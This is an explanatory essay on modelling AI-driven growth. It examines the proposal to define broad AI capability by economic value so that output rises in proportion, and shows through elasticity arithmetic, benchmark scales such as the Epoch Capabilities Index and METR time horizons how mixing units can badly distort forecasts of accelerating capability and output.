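# Defining broad AI capabilities by economic value, and assuming that output rises in proportion

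## What does it mean to define broad AI capability by economic value?

Broad AI capability is the ability of AI systems to contribute to economic output in general. Economists who model AI progress need a number for it, but no agreed unit exists. One solution is to define broad capability by its economic value, so that output is proportional to capability. Doubling capability then means doubling output by definition, and economists don't have to estimate separately how much output a more capable system brings.

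In half a sentence of a footnote in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest defining broad AI capabilities by economic value and assuming that output rises in proportion. Recursive self-improvement is a loose name for feedback from what AI systems can do to how fast developers improve them. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects the competing terms and definitions since 1965, and the nine economists avoid the phrase as a technical term. They ask whether AI could bring about a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that speeds up even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. Economic output comes last in their model, as one of the things that more capable AI would change.

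### The model behind the footnote

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its AI version, the central quantity is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method produces an equally good AI model with half the compute, A doubles. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold.

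In Jones's version, the pace of improvement depends on the number of researchers and the current level of A. A higher A can speed up improvement, because old discoveries lead to new ones, or slow it down, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Cunningham and colleagues add AI to this model, which then works in the following steps.

1. Human researchers, with help from existing AI systems, find better algorithms, and A rises.
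2. Better algorithms, together with training compute, yield systems that perform tasks better. The model treats this AI capability (C) as a single number.
3. More capable systems give more help with the search for algorithms, which starts the next round.
4. More capable systems also raise economic output (Y), the value of the goods and services produced.

The paper calls the circle from algorithms to capability and back to algorithms the core feedback loop. It allows output to mean either a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm, and the difference matters a good deal for the shortcut.

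The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes when other inputs stay the same. If a 1% rise in capability raises output by 0.5%, the elasticity of output with respect to capability is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 however capable the systems become, output grows with the square root of capability, so capability has to quadruple for output to double. Output is proportional to capability only if the elasticity is one at every level of capability.

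The elasticity of a chain of links is the product of the elasticities of its links. The core feedback loop has two links, one from algorithmic efficiency to capability and one from capability to further algorithmic improvement. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of their elasticities, plus any direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, exceeds one. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for risk, Whitfill and Cunningham say they are interested in these links because they want to forecast capabilities, and they call the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain. Given that aim, it is unsurprising that they discuss the link from capability to output in a footnote.

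### Why capability splits in two

In this model, a single number for capability represents both how much AI systems help with AI research and how much they add to output, but the same skill may not serve for both. Cunningham and colleagues point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, and the search for cheaper ways to train a model looks much like one. Ordinary scaling might carry AI past human researchers at that work while a shortage of suitable data holds it back in other practical fields. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability (C1), the ability of AI to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability (C2), the ability that affects economic output.

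In the diagram of the split model, better algorithms raise both narrow capabilities (C1) and broad capabilities (C2). An arrow leads from C1 back to algorithmic improvement, but C2's only arrow leads to output.

C2 is not part of the research loop because the next round of research doesn't depend on it. A system that finds faster training methods speeds up the next round whether or not it can also settle an insurance claim. We could therefore know exactly how strong the loop is without knowing whether output would speed up. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

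The separation depends on fixed compute. In a richer version of the model, higher output pays for more chips and data, which raise capability, which raises output again. Cunningham and colleagues think such effects are clearly happening at the level of a single AI firm. This version again measures capability with a single number, so the link from capability to output becomes part of the feedback loop, and its elasticity is one of five further numbers that someone would have to estimate.

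They also call the sharp division between the two kinds of capability "a strong simplification". Rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check would probably include programming, algorithm design and many parts of mathematics, and businesses pay for programming. A narrowly skilled system trying to improve its benchmark scores might also discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which could quickly make it useful for other tasks.

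Because of the overlap, if C2 is defined by economic value, income from programming counts toward it even if AI has improved only at programming. One lucrative skill can therefore produce a high C2 in money terms without AI being broadly capable.

### What the footnote proposes

Before they turn to output, Cunningham and colleagues work out when broad capability would accelerate. Their condition includes a superelasticity, a term for how the link from algorithms to broad capability strengthens or weakens as algorithms improve. In the footnote to this condition, they observe that a corresponding condition for output needs another superelasticity, for the link from broad capability (C2) to output (Y). They then suggest that "for practical purposes we could define broad capabilities by their economic value", and so that output is proportional to broad capability (Y ∝ C2).

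Whitfill and Cunningham say only that output could rise in proportion to broad AI capability, and they give no data or argument that it does. None of their numerical results depends on this assumption. When they put estimates into the acceleration condition, they use a single capability number and consider only the research loop, and they describe even that calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list estimating the loops that run through the economy as future work.

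The shortcut, offered in passing, is a choice of units. Once C2 means the economic value in question, Y ∝ C2 is true by definition, just as a metre is 100 centimetres. This differs from the "proportionality thesis" that the philosopher David Chalmers put forward in 2010, which Cunningham includes in the survey of definitions. Chalmers's thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and someone could discover that it is false.

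Cunningham and colleagues make a similar choice elsewhere in the paper and explain its consequences. For the calibration, they define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for AI models that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. On that scale, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. That figure means little by itself because it depends on how the capability scale is defined. The product of the two elasticities, from algorithms to capability and from capability to research effort, does not depend on the scale. If capability were instead defined as the 6.5th root of their measure, the first elasticity would be 1, the second would be 6.5 times as large as before, and the loop as a whole would be just as strong.

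The chain from algorithms through broad capability to output works the same way. Defining C2 by economic value sets the elasticity of output with respect to C2 to one. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.2% to output, then C2 in the new units also rises by 0.2%. The definition doesn't change how much algorithmic efficiency affects output.

### Why a modeller would want it

To say that output rises in proportion to capability, one needs a scale on which one system can have twice the capability of another. Such a scale needs a true zero and equal steps that always stand for equal differences. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reviews the usual ways of scoring AI systems and concludes that none of them provides even the equal steps for capability itself. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for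 AI services, uses an estimated capability scale whose origin and unit are arbitrary. Money does have a true zero, and twenty dollars is twice ten. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, but cautions that what customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth and may not show how much capability it represents.

The definition also lets modellers avoid estimating a quantity for which there is little data. In their table of existing measurements, Cunningham and colleagues write "Little direct evidence" beside the elasticity of GDP to capabilities. Without the definition, a modeller who wants a result about output would have to guess this elasticity and how it changes as capability grows. The definition removes both guesses from the equations, but the modeller still doesn't know how much improvements in algorithms increase capability, which is now measured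 in money.

Many people wanted to know about output in the first place. Cunningham's survey shows that writers describe very advanced AI in two ways. Some describe what the machines can do, as I. J. Good did in 1965 when he wrote about a machine that could design even better machines. Others describe economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus, in 2021, defined a singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in 2018, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. If Y ∝ C2, statements about capability can be translated directly into statements about growth, and vice versa, but only for one meaning of "capability".

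Capability could also be measured in units other than money. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ties capability to the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and treats research output per unit of compute, on the tasks AI already does, as a separate quantity. This share runs from zero to one and doesn't require prices, but it measures only a narrow capability, AI research. A similar measure of broad capability would require a list of tasks for the whole economy and a decision about how much each task counts. Wages or prices are the obvious weights, so the measure would probably still depend on economic value.

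### Three claims in one formula

"Output is proportional to broad capability" can mean three different things, and support for one is not support for the others.

People who define broad AI capability by economic value may mean that economic value can serve as its unit. No experiment can refute a definition, but a definition can still be bad. Lewis gives the example of a happy childhood understood as "proportional to the dollar value of birthday presents received". The economic value of an AI system can change for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose a rival's price cut halves what a firm earns from a model. The model can still do everything it did the day before, but its capability has halved if measured by the firm's revenue. How much this matters depends on which economic value is measured and what the measurement is for.

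They may instead mean that, with value as the unit, output is proportional to capability by definition. This holds only if the value in the definition is the same quantity as the output in the formula, up to a constant factor. Suppose Y is GDP, C2 is the value that AI adds, and AI accounts for $2 of every $100. If that value doubles while the rest of the economy stays the same, GDP rises from $100 to $102, so capability rises by 100% and output by 2%. For the two to be proportional, C2 would have to stand for the whole of GDP, which is hard to recognise as a property of AI systems. The problem doesn't arise if Y is the revenue of a firm that sells only AI, because all of that revenue is payment for AI.

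Most readers, though, will probably take "output rises in proportion to capability" as an empirical claim about capability measured in some other way, such as by benchmark scores or the length of the tasks a system can complete. On this reading, the elasticity of output with respect to capability is a fact about the economy, and it may be one, 0.5, or something that changes from year to year. If it is 0.5, output doubles when the capability score quadruples. Capability as defined by economic value also doubles, so the two descriptions are consistent. A forecaster makes a mistake by expecting the score to quadruple and then predicting four times the output on the grounds that output is proportional to capability.

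Economists who study child development face a similar problem. Children's skills have no natural unit, so some economists fix the scale by "anchoring" it to an adult outcome. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, found that certain restrictions on the scale look like harmless choices of unit but are unnecessary and lead to estimates that stay wrong however much data one has. If the rest of a model already determines the scale of a hidden quantity, a further choice of scale is an assumption about the world. Freyberger advises researchers to "carefully check if imposed restrictions are in fact normalizations".

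The same can happen with broad AI capability. Suppose an analyst measures C2 on the scale from the calibration, the exponential of the ECI, and then adds Y ∝ C2 from the footnote. Each extra point on the index then multiplies both capability and output by about 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, and with Y as GDP, moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would nearly triple the economy. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim this. They use that scale for the research loop and never combine it with the footnote.

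## How does the shortcut affect growth projections?

A modeller who measures broad capability (C2) in money at every step of a projection will forecast the same output as one who uses any other scale consistently, because the shortcut only moves an unknown from one link of the chain to another. But if the modeller measures capability in money for one link and by benchmark score for the next, the projection can be wrong by almost any factor. It can also show output growth speeding up when it would really slow down. Both results follow from the conditions under which algorithms, capability and output accelerate.

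### When algorithms, capability and output accelerate

Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) is 1% higher, with the same researchers and compute. This changes the pace at which algorithms improve, both directly and through the help of more capable AI systems. The total elasticity, E, is the resulting percentage change in that pace.

The pace is how much A rises in a year, and the growth rate is that rise divided by A. If A doubles and the yearly rise doubles too, the growth rate stays where it was. It goes up only if the yearly rise more than doubles. So algorithmic efficiency accelerates if

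E > 1.

With a hypothetical E of 1.4, for instance, doubling A multiplies the yearly rise by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues report that the corresponding elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there takes more and more research effort.

Growth doesn't necessarily become infinite when E is above one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a neglected class of growth paths that are faster than exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up. To reach one, the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. E could also be above one this year and below one the next, in which case the acceleration would be temporary.

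The growth rate of broad capability, C2, is the growth rate of A multiplied by the elasticity of C2 to A. If that elasticity is constant, C2 accelerates exactly when A does. If it falls as algorithms improve, A grows faster and faster, but each 1% increase in A raises C2 by a smaller percentage.

The superelasticity measures the second force. It is the percentage change in an elasticity when A grows by 1%. Say a 1% gain in A at first raises C2 by 0.20%, and by the time A has doubled, a 1% gain raises it by only 0.15%. The elasticity has lost a quarter of its value over one doubling, which makes the superelasticity about −0.4. If S1 stands for the superelasticity of C2 to A, broad capability accelerates if

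E + S1 > 1.

An S1 of −0.4 would therefore use up the whole margin that an E of 1.4 provides.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how the link can weaken, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. While A is smaller, a 1% gain in A raises capability by 1%. Once A exceeds compute, further gains in A do not raise capability unless compute also grows. The example deliberately exaggerates a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has so far favoured very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers, or an AI system doing their work, might look for a different kind of algorithm.

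Output has one more link. Its growth rate is the growth rate of A, times the elasticity of C2 to A, times the elasticity of output (Y) to C2. Let S2 be the percentage change in this last elasticity when A grows by 1%. Output accelerates if

E + S1 + S2 > 1.

S2 is the change in the elasticity linking output to C2 for each percent change in A. Someone who has measured that change for each percent change in C2 instead has to multiply it by the elasticity of C2 to A before adding it in.

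### What the shortcut removes, and what it doesn't need

If output is proportional to C2, the elasticity of output to C2 is constant at one, so S2 is zero and the condition for output becomes the same as the condition for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the definition for this reason.

The same simplification follows from a weaker assumption than strict proportionality. Suppose output follows a power law, Y = kC2^n, where k and n are constants. The elasticity of output to C2 is then n at every level of C2, so S2 is again zero. Strict proportionality is the special case in which n is one.

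A forecaster needs to know n to project how fast output will grow, but not to project whether growth will speed up or slow down. If C2 grows by 10% a year, output grows by about 10% when n is one, 5% when n is 0.5 and 1% when n is 0.1.

With a benchmark score as C2, a constant elasticity is still an empirical claim, and it may be false.

### Why a change of units can't change the answer

The elasticity of output (Y) to algorithmic efficiency (A) is the elasticity of C2 to A multiplied by the elasticity of Y to C2. When two factors change by small percentages, their product changes by the sum of those percentages, so S1 + S2 is the superelasticity of output to algorithmic efficiency. C2 doesn't appear in this superelasticity, so relabelling C2 can't change how fast output responds to better algorithms or whether that response is weakening.

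For example, replacing capability (C2) with its square doubles the elasticity of C2 to algorithms (A), halves the elasticity of output to C2, and leaves both superelasticities unchanged. Other changes of scale shift the superelasticities by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum stays the same. Defining C2 as economic value makes S2, the superelasticity of output to C2, zero, so S1, the superelasticity of C2 to A, equals the whole sum. If the response of output to algorithms was weakening before the redefinition, it weakens just as much afterwards, but the weakening is now in the link from algorithms to capability.

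Defining C2 as economic value changes the meaning of S1. As Cunningham and colleagues explain the model, S1 is about skill, and it might be negative because a shortage of data keeps better algorithms from producing systems that are good at practical work. Under the economic definition, S1 also includes whatever keeps good systems from adding to output, such as slow adoption or work that only people can do. An AI researcher who found that the data shortage wasn't serious therefore couldn't conclude that S1 is close to zero, because S1 would also depend on these other obstacles.

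### An example with work that only people can do

Suppose that every unit of output needs some work that AI can do and some that only people can do, and that the time for the two adds up. If H is the output the economy could reach with unlimited AI, because human-only work then sets the pace, and C2 is the output it could reach if the human part took no time, then

1/Y = 1/H + 1/C2.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula for a different purpose, to show how progress on one algorithm stalls when a model also depends on another algorithm that AI isn't helping to improve. Here H is fixed at 100 and E at 1.4. C2 is set equal to A, which makes S1 zero and keeps the link from algorithms to capability as simple as possible.

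The elasticity of output to C2 is H/(H + C2), and S2 is −C2/(H + C2). While C2 is small, output grows almost as fast as C2. As C2 grows, human-only work takes up a larger share of total time, so further gains in C2 save little time. The table below shows how the economy changes as C2 grows, with the speed of algorithmic progress chosen so that C2 grows by 10% a year when it reaches 100.

| C2 | Yearly growth of C2 | Elasticity of output to C2 | Output | Yearly growth of output | E + S1 + S2 |
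|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.91 | 9 | 3.62% | 1.31 |
| 50 | 7.6% | 0.67 | 33 | 5.05% | 1.07 |
| 67 | 8.5% | 0.60 | 40 | 5.10% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0.50 | 50 | 5.00% | 0.90 |
| 400 | 17.4% | 0.20 | 80 | 3.48% | 0.60 |

Capability accelerates throughout the table. Output also accelerates at first, but its growth rate peaks when C2 reaches two thirds of H and then falls. At C2 = H, S2 is −0.5 and the sum is 0.9, so capability growth is speeding up while output growth is slowing down. The gap between capability and output can grow without limit. If E stayed at 1.4 forever, C2 would become infinite 25 years after it passed 100, while output would only double, from 50 to 100.

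The shortcut sets C2 equal to Y, so broad capability is 50 instead of 100 at the same moment in the same economy. The elasticity of output to capability is one and S2 is zero. But a 1% gain in A now raises capability by only 0.5%, and this elasticity falls by 0.5% for every further 1% gain in A, so S1 is −0.5. The sum is 0.9 and output growth slows, both as before.

The new units change how capability is described. Broad capability accelerates towards infinity in the old units, but slows down in the new ones as it approaches a ceiling of 100. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about this economy and still disagree about whether broad capability is accelerating, because they use "broad capability" to mean different quantities.

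A projection can go wrong by combining S1 = 0 from the original description, where C2 equals A, with S2 = 0 from the redefinition, where C2 equals Y. Each value is correct on its own scale, but adding both to E gives 1.4 instead of the correct 0.9, which leads to a forecast that output growth will speed up.

### Mixing money with benchmark scores

Someone could make the same mistake with empirical estimates. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency is close to zero. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the benchmark score from their calibration, which rises by roughly the same amount each time training compute doubles. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the elasticity of exp(ECI), the exponential of the index, is about 6.5 at every level, so the superelasticity is zero.

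This zero applies to capability measured as exp(ECI), while the footnote's zero, for the link from capability to output, applies to capability measured in money. Cunningham and colleagues never combine the two. If a modeller did, output would accelerate whenever algorithmic progress did, no matter how much work only humans could do or how slowly AI was adopted.

Assuming that output is proportional to exp(ECI) gives implausible growth projections. The elasticity of exp(ECI) with respect to training compute is 6.5, so doubling compute multiplies exp(ECI) by 2^6.5, or about 90, and GDP would also rise 90-fold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so compute alone would have multiplied GDP by at least 8,000 every year.

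exp(ECI) may be an odd choice of scale, and a different scale would give a different answer, though not necessarily a more sensible one. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, warns that other things people care about need not rise linearly with it. Its example is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's trend data. We can use these figures to work out what "output is proportional to capability" would imply for GDP on three scales, all built on the same benchmark results.

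| Scale on which capability is proportional to GDP | GDP after one doubling of training compute | GDP after one year of progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| exp(ECI) | 90 times as large | 1.2 million times as large |
| Time horizon | 1.9 times as large | 7 times as large |
| ECI points, starting at 150 | 3% larger | 9% larger |

The figures in the last row happen to look almost reasonable because of the scale Epoch AI chose. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range. Had it chosen 30 and 50, a year of progress from GPT-5's level would add 28% to GDP instead of 9%. The choice of scale also affects the superelasticity. For a model at 150, the ECI has a superelasticity to training compute of about −0.04. If Epoch AI had set the two models at 0 and 20, the figure for that same model would be about −0.3.

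The problem is assuming that output rises in proportion to a scale chosen for a different purpose. This is not a criticism of the ECI itself, whose makers say plainly that its absolute values have no meaning.

### When output pays for more compute

So far, output has been the last thing the model calculates, so a mistake about output could affect only the output forecast. In the richer version of the model, output also funds chips and data, so the same mistake affects everything else the model forecasts.

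Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop the general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models networks of research sectors that raise one another's productivity. In their model, automating research can overcome diminishing returns to ideas because advances in one sector help research in the others and higher output finances more research everywhere. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. How strongly output responds to AI therefore matters to the growth projections of such a model.

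Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI and find that algorithmic efficiency accelerates if three terms add up to more than one.

- The core loop between algorithms and capability. Its strength is the product of its two elasticities, divided by one minus the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries.
- The loop through training compute and data. More capable AI raises output, output pays for bigger training runs and more data, and these make AI more capable. Its strength is the elasticity of output to capability, multiplied by the sum of capability's elasticities to training compute and to data.
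- The loop through research compute. Better algorithms raise capability and so output, and output pays for the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. Its strength is the elasticity of output to algorithmic efficiency, multiplied by the sum of the elasticities of algorithmic improvement to those two uses of compute, and divided by the same quantity as the core loop.

Under the condition, additions to the stocks of compute and data rise in proportion to output. If output is 1% higher, firms add 1% more chips that year than they otherwise would.

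With the mixed units, the elasticity of output to capability is one, from the shortcut, and the elasticity of capability to training compute is 6.5, from the exp(ECI) scale. The loop through training compute and data then has a strength of at least 6.5, which meets the condition for acceleration whatever the facts about the economy. Each doubling of compute would multiply the growth rate of compute by about 45. Cunningham and colleagues note that their three-term formula assumes a strength below one for this loop, since above one the loop would produce an acceleration by itself. A modeller who uses the mixed units therefore can't use the formula to check for acceleration.

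With consistent units, the projection doesn't depend on how capability is scored, because capability cancels out of every term. The core loop goes from algorithms to capability and back. In the other two loops, the elasticity of output to capability is always multiplied by the elasticity of capability to something else, which gives the elasticity of output to that something else. For training compute, this is the percentage by which GDP rises when training compute rises by 1%, which is hard to measure.

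On the exp(ECI) scale, the loop through training compute would reach a strength of one by itself if each additional ECI point raised output by about 15%. At 14 points a year, GDP would then grow more than eightfold annually. Actual growth is far slower, so for whole economies the strength of this loop is far below one. It can be stronger for a single AI firm. If a firm's revenue triples in a year in which the index rises by 14 points, and better models are the only reason, each point raises revenue by about 8% and the loop has a strength of about 0.5. However, the assumption that spending follows revenue fits such firms badly, because investors fund much of their spending.

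The shortcut fixes the elasticity of output to capability, which is hard to estimate, and leaves four of the five extra elasticities that this version of the model needs. But it makes one of those four, the elasticity of capability to training compute, harder to estimate. Modellers could estimate it from benchmark data when capability was a benchmark score. When capability is measured by economic value, it becomes the elasticity of output to training compute, which they can't estimate from benchmark data.

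### The 15 percent threshold for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues use the exp(ECI) scale properly when they estimate whether AI is already helping AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. They rearrange the condition for the core loop into a product of three numbers. An acceleration in algorithmic efficiency sustains itself if the product is greater than one.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments all triple each year, which makes the return one. It admits that this leaves out a recent change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency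 is not, the return is below one.

The next number, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5 on the exp(ECI) scale. They have almost no evidence for the last number, the elasticity of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it must be. For 1 × 6.5 × the unknown to exceed one, the unknown must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic would meet the threshold if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its researchers 15% more productive.

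Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates to see how far off this is. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding tool Claude Code, and studies at the time didn't show conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the document Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point. To average 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

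Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very probably too high. Engineers' tasks are also only part of research, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller than the effect on those tasks. There are also general reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that an earlier staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It attributed this to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and to the difficulty people have in giving calibrated answers to questions of this kind.

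These are all reasons to think that the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect per point has been rising, so the most recent points could have a larger effect than the average.

The threshold is also uncertain. The 6.5 comes from a regression across many models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, tries to separate them using three families of Llama models. Models within each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The families' average slope, converted to ECI points using the two anchor models, is between 4 and 5.

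A lower slope would by itself raise the threshold to between 20% and 25%. But it also means that more of the past progress must have come from algorithms, which raises the return to research, and the two corrections largely cancel. The threshold depends mainly on how many index points better algorithms add each year while compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 7 points. The central estimate from Ho and colleagues is 7 to 9, which puts the threshold at 13% to 16%, close to the original. Their full range is much wider, from about 2 points a year to almost 15, which would put the threshold anywhere from 7% to 46%. An estimate of 9% falls inside that range. The calibration therefore suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration up to spring 2026 is unlikely, but it is far from ruling one out. Two of the nine economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, write in their note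 for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in capabilities.

The shortcut doesn't affect any of this. None of the three numbers involves output, and once capability is split in two, the loop runs through narrow capability (C1) alone. Even with a single number for all AI capability, measuring it in money wouldn't change the requirement, since Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the loop doesn't depend on the normalization. If one ECI point raises output by 1%, then in money the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is 0.065 instead of 6.5, and the elasticity of research effort to capability has to exceed about 15 instead of 0.15. The requirement is the same in both units, because research must become 15% more productive for every 1% rise in output, which is the rise that one ECI point brings.

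## Can AI capability be measured without economic value?

Researchers often measure AI capability without reference to money, using test scores, indices and the length of tasks that AI can complete. These measures show fairly well which of two systems is better, but they are much worse at showing how much better, which an economic model of growth requires. This limitation is the best argument for the proportionality shortcut, because a critic who finds dollars an arbitrary measure of broad capability has to offer another scale, and the other scales also depend on choices that no data can settle.

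### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what we can conclude from their numbers. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale because they show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much.

Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. The glossary entry *Interval scaling* (2021) uses it as an example, since the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Length, weight and money are ratio scales, because they have a true zero as well as equal steps.

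An elasticity compares percentage changes, so a modeller needs a ratio scale for capability. An interval scale, which has equal steps, nearly suffices because the exponential of the index can serve as the capability number, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Changing the index's arbitrary unit then only raises capability to a different power, which leaves the superelasticities unchanged. If the steps are unequal, however, an apparent slowdown or acceleration in capability may come from the scale.

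### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its steps

No single test covers the whole range of AI systems, since old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the underlying model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

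score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The slope α_b determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of one, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model three units above scores 95%.

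A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, because other models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks link them. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

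This would still leave an interval scale if the steps were equal. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But this depends on the ECI's assumption that scores follow a logistic function of capability. In the example above, three equal steps in capability raise the score by 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. If scores were instead assumed to rise in a straight line with capability, the same gains in score would represent smaller and smaller steps in capability.

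The data barely help to choose between the two. In an essay on the missing y-axis (Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August 2026), Gregory Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted about equally well (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Lewis doesn't think the choice matters much for the overall picture, though it can change the gaps between particular models.

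A more serious problem raised in the essay is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and from 2024 many of these tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as AI companies were introducing models trained for that kind of reasoning. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. Lewis suggests that part of this acceleration may come from a change in what the index measures, and finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The same pattern would appear if progress had accelerated and the index had recorded it correctly, so Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. This uncertainty is a problem for a growth model, because its results depend on whether capability is accelerating.

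The index also leaves out speed and price, although both matter to anyone paying for AI. Specialised models can score low even when they are very good at their speciality. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful tasks.

### Time horizons have a natural unit

METR's time horizon looks like a way out, because minutes have a true zero and an hour is twice as long as half an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people attempt most of 170 tasks and timed them. The tasks ranged from picking out a file by its name, which takes seconds, to programming work that takes many hours. AI systems then attempted the same tasks. For each system the researchers fitted the curve

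probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

One of the paper's main authors explains in a January 2026 note for METR that this stands for the amount of human labour an AI system can replace. It is easy to misread it as the time the system can work alone.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

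The length of a task depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Because this ratio varies, switching from one group's times to the other's could change the doubling time as well as the horizons. If the maintainers were always ten times as fast, using their times would shrink all horizons tenfold and leave the doubling time the same.

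The individual figures are also imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the test tasks are that long, and the human completion times are often guesses rather than measurements. METR reported in a March 2026 note that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The trend is more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

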